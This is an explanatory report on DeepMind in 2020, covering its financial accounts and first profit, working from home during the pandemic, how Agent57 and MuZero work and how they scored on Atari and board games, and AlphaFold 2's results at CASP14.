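# DeepMind in 2020: Agent57, MuZero, AlphaFold 2 and safety research during the pandemic

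## The company in 2020: its owner, its accounts and work from home

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for around £400 million. Both companies now belong to Alphabet, the holding company that Google's founders set up in 2015. In 2020 DeepMind had about 1,000 staff. Its long-term aim was artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could learn the whole range of intellectual tasks people can do.

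DeepMind had three major research results in 2020. Agent57 became the first program to beat a human baseline on every game in a standard set of 57 Atari video games. The journal *Nature* published a paper on MuZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi without knowing their rules in advance. AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a blind contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team also worked on safety, which meant making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. The company reported its first annual profit for 2020, though that figure needs careful interpretation.

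### Reinforcement learning

DeepMind's main method was reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system, called the agent, by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The agent observes an environment, chooses actions according to a rule called its policy, and receives rewards. The reward function is the formula, or sometimes the learned model, that turns what happens into a reward. The discount factor, usually written γ, is a number just below 1 that sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. A reward k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, so the agent tries to maximise the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over future steps.

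Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a coin one step to its left and a chest six steps to its right, and the game ends when it reaches either. The reward function gives 1 for the coin, 10 for the chest and nothing for anything else. The coin's reward comes on the next step and counts in full, so it is worth 1. The chest's reward comes five steps later, so it is worth 10γ⁵, where γ is the discount factor. That is about 9.5 if γ is 0.99 and about 0.3 if γ is 0.5. The best policy is therefore to walk right if γ is 0.99 and left if it is 0.5, which is far lower than researchers normally use.

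The agent isn't told which policy is best. It starts by moving more or less at random, and training makes the moves that led to more reward more likely. An agent that settles early on the coin may never find the chest. Agent57's designers had to deal with this problem on a much larger scale. In *deep* reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy or estimates the future rewards used to derive one.

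Reinforcement learning suits a research laboratory better than a business. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) points out that developers often have to train such a system in the environment where it will work, which many organisations cannot afford. AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the strategy game StarCraft II, cost millions of dollars and has little use elsewhere without further expensive work. AlphaFold 2 is a partial exception because it learned mainly from known protein structures rather than from rewards.

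### The accounts for 2019 and 2020

DeepMind Technologies Limited's accounts for 2020 appeared in October 2021 at Companies House, the public register where British companies file their accounts. They were very different from the 2019 accounts.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | £266m | £826m |
| Costs | £717m | £780m |
| of which staff costs | about £468m | about £467m |
| Turnover as a share of costs | 37% | 106% |
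| Result for the year | £477m loss | £44m profit |

DeepMind's turnover more than tripled in 2020, while its costs rose by about 9%. Turnover went from 37% of costs in 2019 to about 106% in 2020. Had it stayed at 37%, DeepMind would have taken in about £290 million in 2020 and lost about £490 million before interest and tax, slightly more than it lost in 2019. The move from loss to profit therefore came entirely from higher turnover.

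The staff costs are less certain than the rest. The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* gives £468 million for 2019, and TechTalks gives £467 million for 2020. But CNBC's *Alphabet's DeepMind A.I. lab turns a profit for the first time ever* (2021) reports a rise from £467 million to £473 million, while Hellard's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* gives the £473 million as the 2019 figure. CNBC took the small rise as a sign that a hiring frenzy might be over, while Analytics India Magazine's *Making Sense of DeepMind's First-Ever Profit* took much the same figures as a sign of active hiring. The difference is only a few million pounds and its direction is in doubt, so it supports neither view. On any of these figures, staff were the largest expense, at roughly 60% of costs in 2020, and the total staff bill hardly changed.

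All of the turnover came from inside Alphabet. According to the filing, as quoted by TechTalks, DeepMind earned its revenue through a research and development service agreement with "another group undertaking". It sold nothing directly to the public. Payments between Alphabet subsidiaries cancel out in the group's combined accounts, so DeepMind could move from loss to profit without Alphabet earning any more money from outside the group.

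### Why DeepMind made a profit

The most quoted explanation is "creative accounting", a phrase CNBC attributed to an anonymous source in the AI industry with knowledge of DeepMind. The source doubted that DeepMind had many revenue streams, if any, and said that what Alphabet pays for internal services "can be entirely arbitrary". DeepMind declined to comment on the claim.

One anonymous remark is weak evidence. It is true that no market set the price of DeepMind's research, but "entirely arbitrary" is an overstatement, because transfer-pricing tax rules generally require companies in the same group to charge each other close to what unrelated firms would agree. It is also hard to see whom the trick would have deceived, since Alphabet's shareholders read the consolidated accounts, which exclude the payment.

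A more flattering explanation is that Google was making real and growing use of DeepMind's work, but DeepMind gave no specific reason for the jump, and nobody has pointed to a new application that could have been worth an extra £560 million in a single year. A DeepMind spokesperson told CNBC that the company was "powering products and infrastructure" through its collaborations across Alphabet, and Analytics India Magazine supposed that DeepMind's technology was improving Google's advertising, Maps and Android. City A.M.'s *Google AI unit reports huge losses* mentions lower electricity use in Google's data centres and a more natural voice for the Google Assistant, and DeepMind also worked on predicting traffic. But the data-centre and voice projects predate 2020, and DeepMind was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year while they ran. AlphaFold 2's victory came at the end of November,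 too late to have earned much.

A contract-research arrangement fits the numbers best. One company in a group carries out research, and another pays all its expenses plus a margin and normally owns the results. DeepMind's *Directors’ Report and Financial Statements* (2023), which covers 2022, describes a fee of this sort, made up of the expenses DeepMind incurs in performing the service and a margin based on them. Turnover exceeded costs by about 6% in 2020, 9% in 2021 and 7% in 2022. In 2022, costs fell by £244 million and turnover fell by £284 million. If DeepMind had customers of its own, its income would not normally follow its spending so closely.

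A transfer of intellectual property may help explain the change. According to the filing that City A.M. quotes, DeepMind distributed the property to another group company on 31 October 2019. Its book value of nil is little guide to its worth, because DeepMind's later accounts show that it writes off research spending as it occurs and never records the results as an asset. If the rest of the group owned the results of DeepMind's research from then on, it would make sense for the rest of the group to bear the full cost, and 2020 was the first full year in which it could have done so.

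This is an inference, and it is weaker if the transfer covered only health-related property. City A.M. tied the transfer to Google's takeover of DeepMind's health business, which included contracts with the National Health Service for Streams, an app for hospital staff. If nothing else changed hands, the transfer does not explain why Alphabet began to pay for everything else. The case for a cost-plus fee in 2020 would then rest on the 6% margin and the wording of accounts from two years later. That evidence is still stronger than the evidence for the other explanations. A cost-plus fee would also make sense of the "creative accounting" remark, because the profit would have followed from a decision inside Alphabet about how to pay for research, and no one would have had to falsify anything.

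If the inference is right, the profit is nearly useless as a measure of how well DeepMind did. A company that receives its costs plus a margin earns more by spending more, whether or not the research succeeds. City A.M. wrote at the time, in *Google owned AI firm DeepMind turns profit for first time*, that the 2020 results gave the first sign of Google's purchase paying off. Such a sign would have to come from Google's own sales or savings, which DeepMind's accounts do not cover. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 gives turnover of £1,325 million and profit of £174 million. The income still came from other Alphabet companies, under what the directors now call contract research and development.

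### The waived loan and the limits of independence

Before 2020, Google covered DeepMind's losses largely through loans. At the end of 2018, DeepMind owed £1.04 billion due within a year, including £883 million to Alphabet, according to City A.M.'s *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*. In 2019, Google's Irish unit waived a £1.1 billion loan and the interest on it, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020).

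The £1.1 billion waiver did not produce the 2020 profit, because it came in 2019. DeepMind reported a loss of £477 million even for that year, so it cannot have counted the waiver as income. The waiver almost certainly appears in the later accounts as a "capital contribution" of £1,115 million, which is money that an owner puts into a company without asking for it back. DeepMind had accumulated losses of £834 million at the start of 2021, but the contribution more than covered them and left the company with net assets of £281 million.

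Google also promised to keep funding DeepMind for at least a year after the directors approved the 2019 accounts, according to the same Bloomberg report. Such letters of support are routine where a subsidiary depends on its parent, because directors and auditors must be satisfied that the company can meet its debts. DeepMind had a similar letter from Google when it signed its accounts for 2022, after three profitable years, and for 2024.

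DeepMind's leaders held talks with Google, DeepMind's parent company and funder, about greater independence. In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the talks had ended without success. Suleyman, a co-founder, had by then left for Google, a move he announced in December 2019.

Commentators disagreed about whether DeepMind benefited from its closeness to Google. Analytics India Magazine wrote that Google's refusal to grant more autonomy seemed to be working in DeepMind's favour, and cited the profit. But the profit is not evidence of this if it was a margin on costs. TechTalks raised the concern that a laboratory with a single customer would drift towards research that pays quickly. It cited Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, as a corporate laboratory whose owner left it free to work on fundamental ideas for decades. A cost-plus fee eases that concern in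 one respect, since no individual project has to make money. But Google still controls the total, and so decides how large DeepMind will be.

The later accounts show that DeepMind had little legal independence left. By 2022, other Alphabet companies directly employed its whole workforce, and neither Hassabis nor Legg was among the three people who served as directors of DeepMind Technologies Limited that year. Hassabis still ran the laboratory, and the accounts do not record who chose its research topics.

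### Work from home

On 23 March 2020 the British government told people to stay at home and to travel to work only if they could not do their jobs remotely. DeepMind worked largely from home that year. Its later accounts contain little evidence of this, and only from 2021 onward, in a table of energy use and greenhouse gas emissions.

DeepMind used 2.7 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating in 2021 and 9.7 million in 2022. The increase is consistent with a return to the office, since empty offices need less of both, but DeepMind also reported that it was occupying new offices, which may explain part of the rise. Emissions from business travel and commuting rose from 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to 2,300 over the same two years. This increase is proportionally larger but weaker evidence of a return, because in 2022 the company began to use better data on how its British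 staff travelled to work and to count the heating of remote workers' homes, and it did not recalculate the 2021 figure to match.

Working from home probably disrupted DeepMind less than it would have disrupted a laboratory that runs physical experiments. According to Analytics India Magazine, DeepMind's computing ran mostly on Google's cloud services and specialised AI chips. Researchers can start a training run in a distant data centre as easily from home as from the office in King's Cross. Work with physical robots would be the obvious exception. Energy bills and a roughly constant payroll don't show how much the laboratory lost in conversation, supervision and the training of new staff.

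## Playing games: Agent57 and MuZero

DeepMind tested Agent57 and MuZero on the same 57 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57. MuZero scored higher than Agent57 on most games but fell below the human baseline on six. Which agent did better overall depends on how one combines the scores.

### The human-normalised score

Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers rescale them:

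human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The normalised score sets random play at 0% and the human baseline at 100%. In Skiing, the player steers downhill through gates, and a slower run gives a more negative score. Random play scores −17,098.1, the human baseline −4,336.9 and Agent57 −4,202.6. Agent57 beat random play by 12,895.5 points and the human baseline beat it by 12,761.2, so Agent57's normalised score is about 101%.

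The same percentage can mean different things in different games. The best possible score in Skiing is −3,272, or about 108%, so no agent can beat the human by much. In James Bond the human scored only 274 points more than random play, so Agent57's 135,785 points come to almost 50,000%. That game alone adds about 870 percentage points to Agent57's mean of 4,766%.

Averages also hide failures. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, 2020), a post on DeepMind's website, compares two imaginary agents on 20 tasks. Agent A scores 500% on eight tasks, 200% on four and 0% on eight. Agent B scores 150% on every task. A has the higher mean (240% against 150%) and the higher median (200% against 150%), yet it has learned nothing on eight of the tasks. The 5th percentile reveals this failure because it depends only on the lowest scores. It is 0% for A and 150% for B. With 57 games, the 5th percentile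 lies between the third-worst and fourth-worst results.

### Agent57

Deep reinforcement learning agents had long performed poorly at four games, for two reasons. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, a player may need hundreds of actions to reach the first reward, so an agent that moves at random almost never finds one. In Skiing and Solaris, it is hard to tell which actions earned the reward. A Skiing agent receives its whole reward at the end of the run, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so it has to connect that result with a mistake it made long before.

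DeepMind built Agent57 on an earlier agent called Never Give Up, which dealt with the first problem by adding a reward for novelty to the game's own points. This novelty reward multiplies two factors. The first compares the current screen with a memory of the current episode (a single play of the game) and shrinks quickly as the agent revisits the same places. The second measures how unfamiliar the screen is over the whole of training and stays between 1 and 5. Because the second factor never falls below 1, the agent is still rewarded for reaching new places within an episode, even in a game it has played many times. The comparison with memory uses only features of the screen that the agent's actions can affect. Without that restriction, an agent in a busy street could collect novelty rewards by standing still while traffic passed.

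Like Never Give Up, Agent57 learns 32 policies at once. Policy j maximises the game reward plus βⱼ times the novelty reward, and has its own discount factor γⱼ. In Agent57, as β rises from 0 to 0.3, γ falls from 0.9999 to 0.99. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 90% of its value when γ is 0.9999 and less than 0.01% when γ is 0.99. Distant rewards therefore count for much more in the policies that ignore novelty than in the most exploratory ones.

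The technical paper, *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot et al., 2020), describes three main changes to Never Give Up. The first is to how the agent estimates Q, the total future reward it can expect from an action. Never Give Up used one network for both the game reward and the novelty reward, and learning became unstable when the two differed greatly in size. Agent57 uses a separate network for each and combines their estimates as Q = Q(game) + βⱼQ(novelty).

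The researchers tested this change in a bare room of 15 by 15 squares, where touching a coin earns 1 point and ends the episode. A policy with β = 0 should walk straight to the coin, while a highly exploratory policy should avoid it so that it can keep visiting new squares. With a single network, the β = 0 policy had increasing trouble fetching the coin as the researchers raised the weight on novelty. With two networks, it was much more robust to that increase. The same change took the agent from random-level to nearly perfect play in the Atari game Surround, where scoring a point also sends the player back to the start.

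The second change was in how the agent chooses a policy. Never Give Up played all 32 policies equally often, which wasted experience on exploration in games that needed little of it. Agent57 chooses with a bandit algorithm. Before each episode, the algorithm takes the average game score that each policy has earned recently, adds a bonus for policies it has seldom tried, and usually picks the policy with the highest total, but sometimes picks one at random. It ignores old episodes because the policies keep changing during training. In Skiing, the bandit soon settled on a high discount factor, while in several other games it began with exploratory policies and later moved to far-sighted ones.

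In the third, simpler change, the researchers doubled the length of the sequences used to trace the network's errors back, from 80 steps to 160. This helped most in Solaris.

Agent57 beat the human benchmark on 51 games within the first 5 billion frames, or screen images. It then beat the benchmark on the hard exploration games, and finally on Skiing, after 78 billion frames. Agent57's 5th-percentile score across the games was 116.67%, compared with 0.03% for MuZero.

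In the same paper, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues added the bandit to a version of R2D2, an older DeepMind agent with no novelty reward. This agent beat the human on 54 games and had a higher median score than Agent57, 2,358% against 1,933%. It fell short on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye, which all need long exploration. The novelty reward seems to have let Agent57 beat the human on those three games but lowered some of its other scores.

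The claim that Agent57 beat the human on all 57 games is also uncertain, because its margin in some games was smaller than the spread between training runs. In Skiing the margin was 134 points and the spread across six runs was 608. In Private Eye the margin was about 10,000 points and the spread about 29,500. The paper also reports the agent's best average score at any time during training, which makes its performance look better. In a repeat of the experiment, Agent57 could easily have beaten the human on only 55 or 56 games. Even so, it was close to the human or better on every game, and no earlier agent had come near that.

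### MuZero

Agent57 estimates which action is best without predicting what will happen next in the game, whereas MuZero uses such predictions to plan. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, had already reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by searching through future moves. AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules, which served as a perfect simulator, but MuZero learns its own simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which describes MuZero, appeared as a preprint that November and in *Nature* in December 2020.

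MuZero consists of three functions, which DeepMind trained together as one neural network:

- The representation function turns recent observations, such as board positions or Atari screens, into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and gives a policy, meaning a probability for each action, and a value, meaning the future reward it expects.

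To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of imagined futures. Each simulation starts from the current position and works down the tree, taking the action at each step that maximises Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n). Here Q is the average value found so far for that action, P is the probability from the prediction function, n is the number of times the search has tried the action, N is the total number of tries for all actions at that position, and c is a weight that changes slowly. The second term steers the search towards moves that look promising but it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, MuZero runs the dynamics and prediction functions once, adds the position to the tree and updates the averages along the path. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then favours the actions that the search tried most often.

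For training, MuZero takes a recorded stretch of play and runs the dynamics function forward five steps, using the actions that the agent really took. It then compares its predictions with three targets:

- The policy should match the proportions in which the search tried each action.
- The value should match the final result of a board game. In Atari it should match the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows.
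- The reward should match the reward that the agent received.

The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network learns to imitate the search, which improves the next search. Training does not require the hidden state to resemble the board or the screen. Earlier learned models were often trained to predict every pixel, and used much of their capacity on details that did not affect the choice of action.

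MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It is given the list of legal moves for the actual board position, and the game software determines when a game is over and who has won, so DeepMind's statement that MuZero achieved these results without knowing the rules needs a small qualification. Within its search, MuZero has none of this information. It learns to disregard illegal moves because they never occur in the games it trains on.

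In Atari, MuZero reached a median of 2,041% and a mean of 4,999% after 20 billion frames per game. The Agent57 paper incorrectly lists these as 2,382% and 5,662%, apparently because of a copying error. It has an extra digit in MuZero's scores for Asteroids and Beam Rider, and correcting them accounts for the difference in both averages. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, learns more from each frame by repeating the search on old episodes with the latest network. It reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames, compared with 431% for the best earlier agent with the same amount of data.

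Extra search during play helped MuZero far more in Go than in Atari. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) report in *MuZero* that raising the search time in Go from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds added more than 1,000 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, roughly the gap between a strong amateur and the best professional. In Atari the gains were slight and stopped at about 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the network's first guess. During training, however, more search helped in Ms. Pac-Man, where versions that used more simulations per move learned faster and finished with higher scores.

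The preprint suggested that the learned model was less accurate in Atari, and later work supports this. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained small versions of MuZero on two board games and three Atari games, and added a decoder that turned hidden states back into pictures. Errors grew with each imagined step in every game, but faster in Atari, where the ball in Breakout or the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man blurred or disappeared. Planning made up for some errors, although very large searches made play worse. These networks were much smaller than DeepMind's, so the errors in DeepMind's may have differed in size.

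### How general the agents were

In *DeepMind unveils new details of game-mastering A.I*, Kahn (2020) reported for *Fortune* that DeepMind presented MuZero as a big step towards AI that can handle complicated and uncertain real situations. The evidence for generality was narrower, showing that one learning method, with nearly the same settings, worked on many games. DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so nothing that Agent57 learned in Pitfall helped it in Montezuma's Revenge.

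The human baseline was also modest. For at least 49 of the games, it came from a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours, according to *Atari early* (Grace, 2020), a note for the forecasting research group AI Impacts. Grace easily found higher human scores online. The tester's episodes lasted at most five minutes, whereas Agent57's could last 30, which would favour the agent in any game where points keep accumulating. An agent that beats this baseline plays competently, but it may not play better than skilled people.

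A more serious objection is the amount of data the agent needed. At the console's 60 frames per second, 78 billion frames is about 41 years of continuous play, whereas the tester practised the game for two hours. An agent that needs this much experience can learn only tasks that have a fast, cheap simulator, and most real tasks don't have one.

In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) answered part of this objection with MEME, a successor to Agent57 that beat the human baseline on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. MEME trains all 32 policies on every piece of experience, whereas Agent57 trained only the policy that had produced it. It also passes new information through its value estimates faster, with a safeguard against unstable updates. The results were similar when the simulator sometimes repeated the agent's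 previous action at random, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising a sequence of button presses.

| Agent | Frames per game | Games above human | Median | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | 51 | 2,041% | 0.03% |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 57 | 1,933% | 117% |
| MEME | 1 billion | 57 | 1,185% | 119% |

MEME shows that Agent57 needed most of its data because of fixable faults in its method. MEME still needed about 900 times as much practice as the human tester and learned each game separately.

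The Atari result came earlier than researchers had expected. In a 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when a leading laboratory would be able to outperform professional testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. Grace judged in April 2020 that the task had probably become feasible already. But only about 20 people answered each version of the question, and the survey covered 32 tasks. If the forecasters were well calibrated, about three of those tasks should become feasible by the dates to which they gave a 10% chance, so one early result is weak evidence that researchers underestimate progress in general. Grace also advised waiting for more results.

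### DeepMind's bet and GPT-3

In May 2020, two months after Agent57, the American laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-3, a neural network with 175 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. It had been trained only to predict the next word in text taken mostly from the internet. Given a few examples in its input, it could translate, unscramble anagrams or do simple arithmetic without further training. DeepMind's Atari agents, by contrast, needed a separately trained network for each game.

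Branwen (2020) argued in *The scaling hypothesis* that GPT-3 pointed to the main route to artificial general intelligence. On this view, simple networks become more capable and general as their size, data and computing power grow, and clever algorithms matter much less. Agent57, with its 32 policies, paired networks and bandit, looks like the kind of engineering that scale would make unnecessary.

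DeepMind could have afforded to train a model like GPT-3, so a difference in research judgement more likely explains why it took a different route from OpenAI. *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, compared with DeepMind's total costs of £780 million that year, and the computation at only twice that of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's own Go program from 2017. *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, a later essay, adds that the two laboratories were closer in size than many people thought and that large technology companies funded both.

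There was a good case for DeepMind's judgement. GPT-3 learned from what people had already written, and its training rewarded likely text, whether or not it was correct or useful. Reinforcement learning lets a system try something, see the result and improve, which GPT-3 could not do. AlphaZero and MuZero became stronger than any human player this way, without studying human games. Branwen agreed that text prediction was only part of what was needed, though a big part, and expected developers to plug large pretrained models into other systems. Branwen also claimed MuZero as a success for scale, because its network had learned to search implicitly. This is only partly right, because MuZero also runs an explicit search, and its strength at Go depends heavily on that search.

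Later systems combined the two approaches in the order Branwen's argument suggested. Developers first trained a large network to predict text, then improved it with reinforcement learning. At first the rewards came mainly from models of human preferences, and from about 2024 increasingly from checking answers to mathematical and programming problems. By 2026 this was the standard method for training leading models, including Google's Gemini, and those models worked as agents on long tasks. DeepMind was right that prediction alone would not be enough, but games turned out to be a poor starting point for building a general system.

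Pretraining also reduced the problem that Agent57's novelty rewards had addressed. A model that has read how people solve a kind of problem will sometimes succeed at its first attempts, so it doesn't have to find its first reward by chance. MuZero's ideas lasted longer in specialised work. Guei and colleagues list extensions to simulated physics, environments with chance events and optimisation problems outside games. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's method of search and reinforcement learning to prove mathematical theorems.

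## Predicting protein structures: AlphaFold 2 at CASP14

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and much of what it does depends on that shape. Biologists can read the sequence cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take years. According to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the post announcing the CASP14 result, public databases then held about 180 million protein sequences but only about 170,000 structures.

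AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen argued in 1972 that this should be possible in principle, because the sequence should fully determine the shape. But no program could try every shape, since Cyrus Levinthal had estimated in 1969 that a typical protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ of them.

### How CASP tests predictions

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories are about to solve, or have solved but not yet made public, and release only the sequences. Teams normally have three weeks to submit up to five predictions per protein, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. This made CASP a more independent test than DeepMind's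 Atari evaluations, which the company ran itself on games known in advance.

CASP14 took place between May and July 2020. The organisers' overview, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), reports 97 research groups and more than 67,000 predictions. The organisers dropped one category because the pandemic had closed most of the laboratories that would have supplied partial experimental data for it.

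The main measure is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. Software lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and checks how far each residue (one amino acid in the chain) is from its true place, measured at its central carbon atom. Then

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström of their true place, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Suppose a protein has 200 residues, of which 120 are within 1 ångström, 160 within 2, 190 within 4 and all 200 within 8. The percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, so the score is 83.75.

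Very different errors can produce the same GDT_TS score. A prediction scores 50 if half the residues are exactly right and the other half are more than 8 ångströms out, but also if every residue is 3 ångströms out. GDT_TS also does not measure the positions of side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the backbone and often determine what a protein binds to.

Assessors usually score each domain (a part of a protein that folds as a compact unit) separately, because otherwise a prediction with two perfect domains at the wrong angle would get a low score. But a high domain score doesn't show whether the domains are in the right places relative to each other.

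### How AlphaFold 2 works

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, published in *Nature*. AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row for each protein and one column for each position in the chain. The table contains clues about the protein's shape. When two residues touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so their columns tend to vary together. The program also looks for known structures of related proteins to use as templates, but it can work without them.

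The main part of the network is a stack of 48 blocks, which DeepMind called Evoformer blocks. Each block updates two arrays of numbers. One represents the alignment, and the other has an entry for every pair of residues that describes how the two relate in space. Patterns in the alignment change the pair entries, and the pair entries change how much weight the network gives to different parts of the alignment. Earlier networks passed information from the alignment to the pairs only once.

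The pair entries must also be consistent with one another. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 ångströms from C, then A cannot be more than 10 ångströms from C. Each block therefore updates the A-C entry using the A-B and B-C entries for every possible B.

A second part, the structure module, turns these arrays into a shape. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece with its own position and orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them over several rounds. It lets the chain break during these rounds so that every part can adjust at once. It also predicts the angles of the side chains. Finally, a conventional physical model of the forces between atoms removes small faults such as overlaps, which makes the structure more realistic but does not raise its score.

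The network then takes its own output as additional input and repeats the process, making four passes in all. To follow its progress, the researchers trained extra structure modules that predicted the protein's shape after every block. The right shape appeared within the first few blocks for one bacterial protein, but for ORF8, a coronavirus protein with few known relatives, the predicted shape changed several times and settled only near the end.

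AlphaFold 2 also estimates its own accuracy. It gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which predicts how well the distances to nearby residues will match those measured by experiment. On 10,795 protein chains, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.76. These scores are useful because researchers cannot calculate GDT_TS until an experiment has revealed the true structure.

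The researchers trained AlphaFold 2 on experimental structures made public by April 2018. They then used it to predict structures for about 350,000 further sequences, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and the real structures. This considerably improved accuracy. Training a network took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips, which DeepMind called a modest amount of computing.

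The main component of the first AlphaFold, which won CASP13 in 2018, was a convolutional network, a type developed for images, as *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* explains. The network predicted the distances between residues, and a separate procedure then looked for a structure to fit them. AlphaFold 2 instead produces the coordinates directly, so training can use errors in the final structure to correct every earlier stage.

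### Help from people during the contest

DeepMind entered the category that allows human help. Each week one researcher ran the system and checked its predictions, mainly by looking for low confidence. In *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report that almost all predictions went in unaltered, and describe substantial work on three proteins:

- LmrP carries substances across a cell membrane and can open towards the inside or the outside of the cell. AlphaFold's five predictions all showed nearly the same state. The researchers got the other state by grouping the templates and cutting the alignment from 5,702 sequences to 30. One of the altered predictions matched the experiment best, and raised the best score for the whole protein from 60.8 to 79.3.
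- An RNA polymerase with 2,180 residues was much longer than the fragments used in training, and parts of the predicted structure collapsed. The researchers predicted some of its domains separately and used the results as templates for the whole chain. They later retrained the network on longer fragments, which fixed the fault without manual work.
- ORF8 had only 19 sequences in its alignment. The researchers added five more, built an experimental version of the network that gave several different answers, and submitted mainly the ones with the highest confidence.

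This manual work raised the mean score over all domains by 1.14 points, to 88.0, far too little to explain AlphaFold 2's lead. When the team reran every protein on the automatic system as it stood at the end of the contest, the advantage of the manual work fell to 0.01 points. The rerun slightly favors the automatic system, because the researchers had improved it in response to these same proteins, though without seeing the correct structures. The *Nature* paper provides better evidence that the accuracy did not depend on human help. For 3,144 newer protein chains with no close relative among the training structures, the median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms. This test covered far more proteins than CASP14, though it was not blind.

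### The results

AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was 92.4 across all domains and 87.0 in the hardest class, "free modelling", where no related structure is known. The best of its five predictions scored above 70 on 87 of 92 domains and above 90 on 58. These best predictions averaged less than one point higher than the team's first choices.

According to CASP co-founder John Moult, a score of about 90 is the informal threshold for matching experimental results. DeepMind's announcement gave an average error of about 1.6 ångströms. The *Nature* paper gives a median error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best group. The 0.96 figure excludes the worst-fitting 5% of residues in each domain.

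CASP ranks groups by adding up their z-scores. A z-score is how many standard deviations a group's score on a domain is above the average for all groups. If the average on a domain were 60 and the standard deviation 12, a score of 90 would give a z-score of 2.5. According to CASP's *TS Analysis*, the organisers calculate the z-scores, remove predictions below −2, and recalculate so that a few very bad entries don't distort the average. They then raise any z-scores still below −2 to −2 and add up the results.

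AlphaFold 2's total was 244.0, or 2.65 per domain. The next group, led by David Baker at the University of Washington, had 90.8, or 0.99 per domain. CASP also gives totals in which every negative z-score counts as zero. AlphaFold 2's total is the same in both versions, so it wasn't below average on any domain.

The z-scores measure how far AlphaFold 2 was ahead of its competitors, but a method could lead by as much even if all the predictions were poor. The claim that AlphaFold 2 matched experiments therefore depends on its GDT_TS scores and the size of its errors.

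### The coronavirus proteins

DeepMind had already used an earlier version of the system on the new coronavirus. *Structural biology in the time of COVID-19*, a review, lists AlphaFold's models among the first computed structures of the virus's proteins, which appeared in February and March 2020. They included a model of ORF3a, a protein whose structure nobody had yet determined. DeepMind predicted the structure of ORF8 later, as part of CASP14. By the end of November, experiments had shown both predictions to be highly accurate. The best ORF8 model had a GDT_TS of 87.

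The CASP organisers also asked the research community to model ten of the virus's most difficult proteins. Experiments had revealed two of these structures by the time of the organisers' overview, and AlphaFold's models of those two were by far the most accurate. Biologists would have had trouble knowing this in advance, because independent methods for judging models disagreed widely, and only one of them ranked an AlphaFold model first, for one protein. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold's models were too unlike the others to score well on methods that favour agreement between models. AlphaFold's own confidence scores were a better guide, at least for ORF8, where they correlated strongly with true accuracy.

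The two confirmed predictions are good evidence that AlphaFold was accurate on proteins with few known relatives, but not that it helped fight the pandemic. Experimental structures arrived within months, and DeepMind claimed only that such predictions could be useful in future outbreaks.

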